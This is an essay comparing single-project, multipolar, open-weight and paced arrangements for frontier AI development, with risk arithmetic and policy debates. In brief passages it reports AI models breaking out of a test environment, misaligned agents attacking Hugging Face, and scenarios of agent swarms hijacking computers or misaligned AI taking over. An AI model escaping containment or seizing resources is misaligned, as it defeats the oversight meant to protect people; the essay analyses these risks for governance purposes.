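A world of rival powerful systems has to avoid disaster year after year. If the chance of disaster were 1 per cent each year, that world would have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. Bostrom calls this a state risk, because it continues for as long as the situation does, and contrasts it with a step risk, the danger of a single transition. If a lone project had a 20 per cent risk of disaster at the start and none afterwards, the rivals' accumulated risk would exceed 20 per cent in the 23rd year.

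The conclusion changes if the yearly risk falls. A risk that started at 1 per cent and shrank by a tenth each year would add up to less than 10 per cent however long the rivalry lasted. The outcome therefore depends on whether people learn to manage rival systems faster than competition reduces the safety margin. A lone project probably wouldn't escape lasting risk either. *Against racing to AGI* points out that even if the first very powerful AI is safe and isn't misused, a later one may be unsafe or misused.

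War is one way such a world could break down. In Critch's "flash war", two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks and promise overwhelming retaliation. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In one version, people make the final decision but believe the false alarm. Requiring human approval adds little safety if people lack the time and information to question the alarm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that a race would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. It suggests that automated nuclear launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. This danger depends on how many countries have powerful military AI, so merging the American developers wouldn't remove it.

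Theft of model weights is another continuing risk. In the earlier example, the chance of at least one theft was 70 per cent with three companies and 50 per cent with a single project. Uneven security raises the risk further. If the chances at the three companies are 10, 30 and 60 per cent instead of 33 per cent each, the average is about the same, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 75 per cent. The commenter who gave the example expected a government project to take security at least as seriously as the average company, and worried about the companies below the average.

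The developers' margin for safety doesn't protect anyone from a thief who takes a model and removes its safeguards. But theft can also stop one developer from getting far ahead. *Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that no leading company could keep out a determined state, so a country that fell behind might catch up by stealing the leader's model. Such theft would make domination by one country less likely, but it would give a dangerous system to someone who has done none of the work of making it safe.

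### What could go wrong with a single project

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people who fear these problems overlook the dangers of relying on a single project. An accident there could affect everything that depends on its AI, and thieves and blackmailers would have an obvious target. With several independent systems, a hospital or an electricity company could switch if one failed, provided that the others didn't have the same flaw. But if a single project's system became misaligned, a government could shut it down more easily because it would have only one organisation to deal with.

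The essay also expects one organisation to do less red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) than many would do between them. This may be true of the total but not of the amount per system. Five companies with ten testers each would have fifty altogether, while a single project might have only thirty, but all thirty would be testing the only system that mattered. The better argument for several companies is that their testers would have different ideas about where to look.

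A single project might even provoke a war. Several rival powers already have weapons that could destroy civilisation. If they believed that the project was about to give one country permanent dominance, they might attack before it succeeded. *Against racing to AGI* describes both sabotage and missile strikes on data centres as plausible. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments could easily misjudge who was ahead. They also cite experts who doubt that even superintelligent AI could defeat the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons, but a government that wrongly feared it could might still attack.

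How much a merger adds to this danger depends on what frightens the rivals. Three American companies with a large lead over China might be nearly as alarming as one, since the government could take them over in an emergency. A merger would look more like preparation for a takeover, and it might also increase the lead by pooling the companies' chips. An international project that included the rivals would give them much less reason to attack.

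### Can laws protect the margin?

Airlines compete fiercely, and flying is still very safe. Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that ruthless competition need not produce dangerous technology, and Critch acknowledges that competition has raised safety standards in some industries. If the law grounds every uninspected plane, an airline can't gain on its rivals by skipping inspections, and a careful airline doesn't lose customers because its rivals have to pay for inspections too.

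Making companies pay for the harm they do also helps, up to a point. Suppose a check costs a company 5 million dollars a year and prevents a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would cost other people 1 billion. The expected damage is 10 million a year, so a company that would have to pay for all of it should keep the check. But a company worth only 300 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is 3 million a year and it saves money by dropping the check. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so governments would have to require the important checks in advance.

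Aviation also has advantages that AI may lack. Crashes are public, investigators can usually find the cause, and the industry survives to apply the lesson. A country can refuse to let a badly run foreign airline land, but keeping out a cheap AI service is harder, and keeping out an open-weight model is harder still. Regulators could realistically inspect one frontier developer or eight. It would be much harder to inspect the millions of businesses deciding whether to keep a person in charge of their AI, and having only one developer would not reduce the number of those businesses.

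## How many developers do the main proposals call for, and why?

Proposals for organising frontier AI range from running a single government-backed project to releasing powerful models that anyone can download. Some supporters mainly want to stop misaligned AI from taking over, while others mainly want to stop a company or government from using obedient AI to dominate everyone else. A policy can work well against one danger and badly against the other.

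### A single Western project

If the American developers merged, they would no longer have to race one another, and they could pool their chips. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a merger might reduce racing with China even if it made American AI advance faster, because a country with a long lead has time to stop later. They think the most important time to stop would be between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first becomes capable of causing a catastrophe and safety research is especially valuable.

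The plan could fail if China merged its own developers and closed the gap, or blockaded Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips. A project that politicians had justified as a way of beating China might also be hard to stop, however long its lead. Lengthening the lead from six months to twelve would make misalignment less likely only if the project spent some of the extra time on safety. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. Their best guess is that it wouldn't lower the risk significantly, partly because they expect that regulation can limit racing between Western companies.

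Davidson and Hadshar lean against a merger because they fear it would help people use AI to seize power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers, but a single project could keep its best system for itself. It would also become closely tied to the government because it would have no rivals for the president's attention. The project and the government would then be less able to check each other, which would make a coup easier. A law could limit the project's powers and require it to share its models, but Davidson and Hadshar ask what would make it obey once it was powerful enough to refuse. If misalignment were the only concern, their analysis would give little reason to prefer either arrangement.

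### One base model for many companies

A compromise would centralise only pre-training, the expensive first stage that produces a base model. One project would train the base models, test them for catastrophic risks and do almost nothing else. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products and compete for customers. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend huge profits on lobbying, so it would have less power than a fully merged developer. No Western company could get ahead by rushing to train a bigger base model.

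This plan protects best against misalignment if it arises mainly in pre-training, where the project can look for it. But a dangerous goal might well come from what the companies reward when they adapt the model. Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and adapting an aligned one has a separate 5 per cent chance of making it misaligned.

| | At least one system misaligned | All systems misaligned |
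|---|---|---|
| One project does everything and builds one system | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Five companies adapt the same base model | 30% | 10% |
| Five companies each train and adapt their own | 54% | Under 0.01% |

Sharing a base model is therefore much safer than having five separate lineages if any misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, but much more dangerous if one aligned system can protect everyone. The main objection is that a flaw in the base model would reach every company, leaving no independent system to notice or resist it. Limiting the project's own power would also be hard, because the project would need very capable AI agents to help with its research.

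### A network of public laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that an international network of laboratories should develop safe AI, including AI that can defend people against dangerous systems. He wanted to protect democracy from "rogue AIs", which he defined as dangerous and powerful systems that would carry out harmful goals whether or not anyone intended the result. His case therefore covers both misalignment and deliberate misuse. Sharing the work among several countries would also make it harder for one government to use the results against the others.

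The proposal depends on the laboratories building aligned defensive systems strong enough to counter a dangerous AI before anyone builds one. Commercial developers are the biggest obstacle. Bengio describes a gold rush that could be worth quadrillions of dollars, and opening public laboratories is unlikely to make companies abandon it. If the companies continue, every laboratory that trains its own frontier models adds another lineage that could be misaligned. If the laboratories have much less compute than the companies, their systems may be too weak to defend anyone.

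Governments could solve both problems by giving the laboratories more compute and restricting the companies, but that would be a far larger step than funding research. A smaller step might still help if a cautious public developer encouraged private firms to slow down, as in some versions of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accepts that rival states will have their own developers and relies on those states to deter one another. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres as a last resort. Since every state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual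 Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, so they oppose giving everyone access to the most dangerous systems.

They argue that a state with a superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everybody. Its rivals would have a reason to intervene in either case.

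Deterrence works better against domination than against misalignment, though. A government planning to dominate its rivals knows what it is doing and can decide to stop, but developers who wrongly believe their system is aligned don't think they are doing anything that deserves an attack. Rival governments would have to recognise the danger from outside before the developers did, and a training run is much harder to interpret than a missile test. If they set the threshold for sabotage low, they might start a war over a harmless project, and if they set it high, the companies within each country could keep racing until they reached it.

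### Powerful AI for everyone

Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. In the Plural future, safety comes from the resilience of billions of well-equipped people. Naam's case is openly based on the fear of domination by humans. Naam thinks the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments.

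Naam published this on 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The breakout was far from a takeover, but it gives people who fear runaway AI some evidence beyond thought experiments. Naam's two futures also leave out most of the proposals people make, since someone can oppose giving everyone the most powerful models without wanting a single AI to run the world.

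Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is also sympathetic to wide access, and he too worries mainly about domination. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he recalls what happened in the nineteenth century to countries that hadn't industrialised when their opponents had. If AI matters as much as industry did, he thinks it natural to want all humanity to share it, instead of letting a small group in one country decide who gets what. He sympathises with the laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. Buterin recognises that people who expect world-destroying AI within three years start from a different premise, and he says he has only medium confidence in his own view.

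Wide access is safe from misalignment only if defenders can cope with the worst system that anyone produces. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and every group that retrains it might create a misaligned version, even if the original was aligned. If 1,000 groups retrained it, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a misaligned version, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one such version. Public weights would also give defenders better tools, but many defenders would run copies of the same model, with the same blind spots. Wide access is also very hard to combine with a pause, because the pause would have to bind everyone who had the weights and enough hardware to train them further.

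### Should careful companies stay in front?

In autumn 2026, people who all worried about misalignment disagreed about whether the more careful companies should stop. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes two plans. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, which he prefers but doesn't want to depend on. Plan C applies if the race continues. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company allows. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, using AI on the brink of superintelligence, and release a hopefully aligned system just before the careless company catches up.

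SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") is Alexander's name for the view that careful companies should stop, and their employees should quit, even if everyone else keeps racing. Alexander thinks this would give up Plan C and do little or nothing to make Plan A more likely.

Plan C has no ideal number of developers. It works best when very few companies lead, all of them careful, and no other company is close behind. Another careful company at the frontier makes it harder for the leaders to agree, and a careless one just behind shortens the time available. Alexander's examples are leads of two and six months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic seems likely to have a lead of less than a month to use. Nobody knows how much alignment research a company could do in a month, even with help from extraordinary AI. The company would also have to trust that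 AI's work before knowing whether the AI was aligned.

Buterin objects that every side could reason the same way. He argues that, apart from its careful tone, Plan C is the same as the crudest nationalist plan: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He criticizes the plan using a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing, between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts racing to build AI in the second group, because a reckless company or a hostile government can do it just as well.

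A company's case for racing depends heavily on how safe it believes it is compared with its rivals. Suppose that only the first superintelligence matters, and that a company believes its own would have a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned and its one rival's would have a 30 per cent chance. If the company stops, the rival wins and the risk is 30 per cent. If it races and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 20 per cent, plus whatever racing adds. Racing is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 10 percentage points. If the company has only an even chance of being right about itself, and would otherwise be no safer than its rival, that margin falls to 5 points. The rival can make the same calculation believing that it is the safer company, but at most one of them can be right.

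*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander favours a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. If bargaining fails, he wouldn't pressure the better side to surrender, just as he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

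Pace instead imagines that drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had foiled the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them too. Unlike Alexander's examples, this comparison reflects the fact that the careful company's own project could kill everyone. But Pace's story includes a government able to arrest both groups, whereas Plan C is meant for a world where no government is stopping anyone.

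Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a less drastic way to stop. One company would pause its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else joined. The company could start immediately because it wouldn't have to negotiate a definition of a pause with its competitors. Alexander's argument about surrender hardly applies, since a company that resumes has lost only part of its lead. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause when others do would be easier to obtain, because keeping it would mean acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies seldom do. A company deciding whether to resume would face some of the same ambiguity.

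Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander less in practice than the argument suggests. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes involve carrying out Plan C well. But he expects reasonable campaigns for companies to stop to help Plan C on balance, though he isn't sure.

### Several developers under common limits

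Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep several developers but slow them all down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons, both about losing control. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable and equally misaligned. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

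Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The plan has three steps: each company admits embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

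*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit both how fast AI can improve itself and the general pace of the frontier. Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down mostly because of misalignment, but one of his main reasons for not stopping is fear that some humans would use AI to dominate others.

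He also rejects the urn argument's assumption that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In his view, a careful company improves everyone's odds by publishing its methods and attracting good staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source, but the effect is plausible. It would need to be fairly large to offset the risk added by another developer. If three developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system, adding a fourth raises the chance of at least one such system unless its influence lowers the chance for each of the four to about 15 per cent.

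*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a limit on self-improvement in which a company waits, say, 60 days before using a new model to train its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public, arguing that anyone who doesn't trust a model with customers shouldn't trust it to build the next one. His version would also give rivals and outside researchers two months to find the model's flaws. A 60-day wait would slow each developer to at most about six such generations a year, but it wouldn't limit the number of developers, so three could still produce 18.

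The most obvious objection to Amodei's plan is that he runs one of the companies it would regulate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose severe fines, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company it audited until both collapsed. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would answer part of this criticism if the companies didn't write its terms.

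### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

A single project could slow down without anyone else's agreement, but several companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A promise to delay better models could look like such a restriction, whatever the motive. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

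*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that his company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Such suits may lead companies to say less in public about their willingness to slow down. That would make restraint harder, because it depends on each company knowing what the others would do.

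Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect their position from newcomers (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they also suggest how to organise safety talks until the federal government takes charge.

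The suspicion is reasonable, because a speed limit that kept the leaders from racing one another could also protect them from being overtaken. But the limit might still help against misalignment. Fewer newcomers would mean fewer new lineages, which pessimists would welcome and optimists would regret.

The companies may not need a broad exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection, and one of the two positions it gave them was that existing antitrust principles make an exemption unnecessary. Gan notes that the Justice Department already judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting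 under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Sharing test methods should pass fairly easily. A shared limit on research is closer to what the law is meant to prevent, so the companies would be safer if Congress or a regulator set the limit for them.

### The White House Accord

The government's main response so far does not limit how fast companies develop AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is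 voluntary and has no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility that laws will later require the same steps.

The accord thus keeps the existing number of developers and is meant to make each one more careful. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because a company that passes every audit still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The audits might make safety research more productive, but the companies would then use part of the improvement to go faster. In one of Gan's examples, safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, and the companies respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 per cent, whereas it would have fallen to 63 per cent if they had kept to their old speed.

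These numbers depend on the starting risk the model assumes, and Gan doesn't measure how well the audits would work. The model also leaves out the chance that an audit finds a misaligned system in time to switch it off, which is one of the best reasons to have audits. Auditors could therefore make several developers safer even if nobody slowed down. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results, so an auditor who found a dangerous flaw in one company's system might have no way to warn the others.
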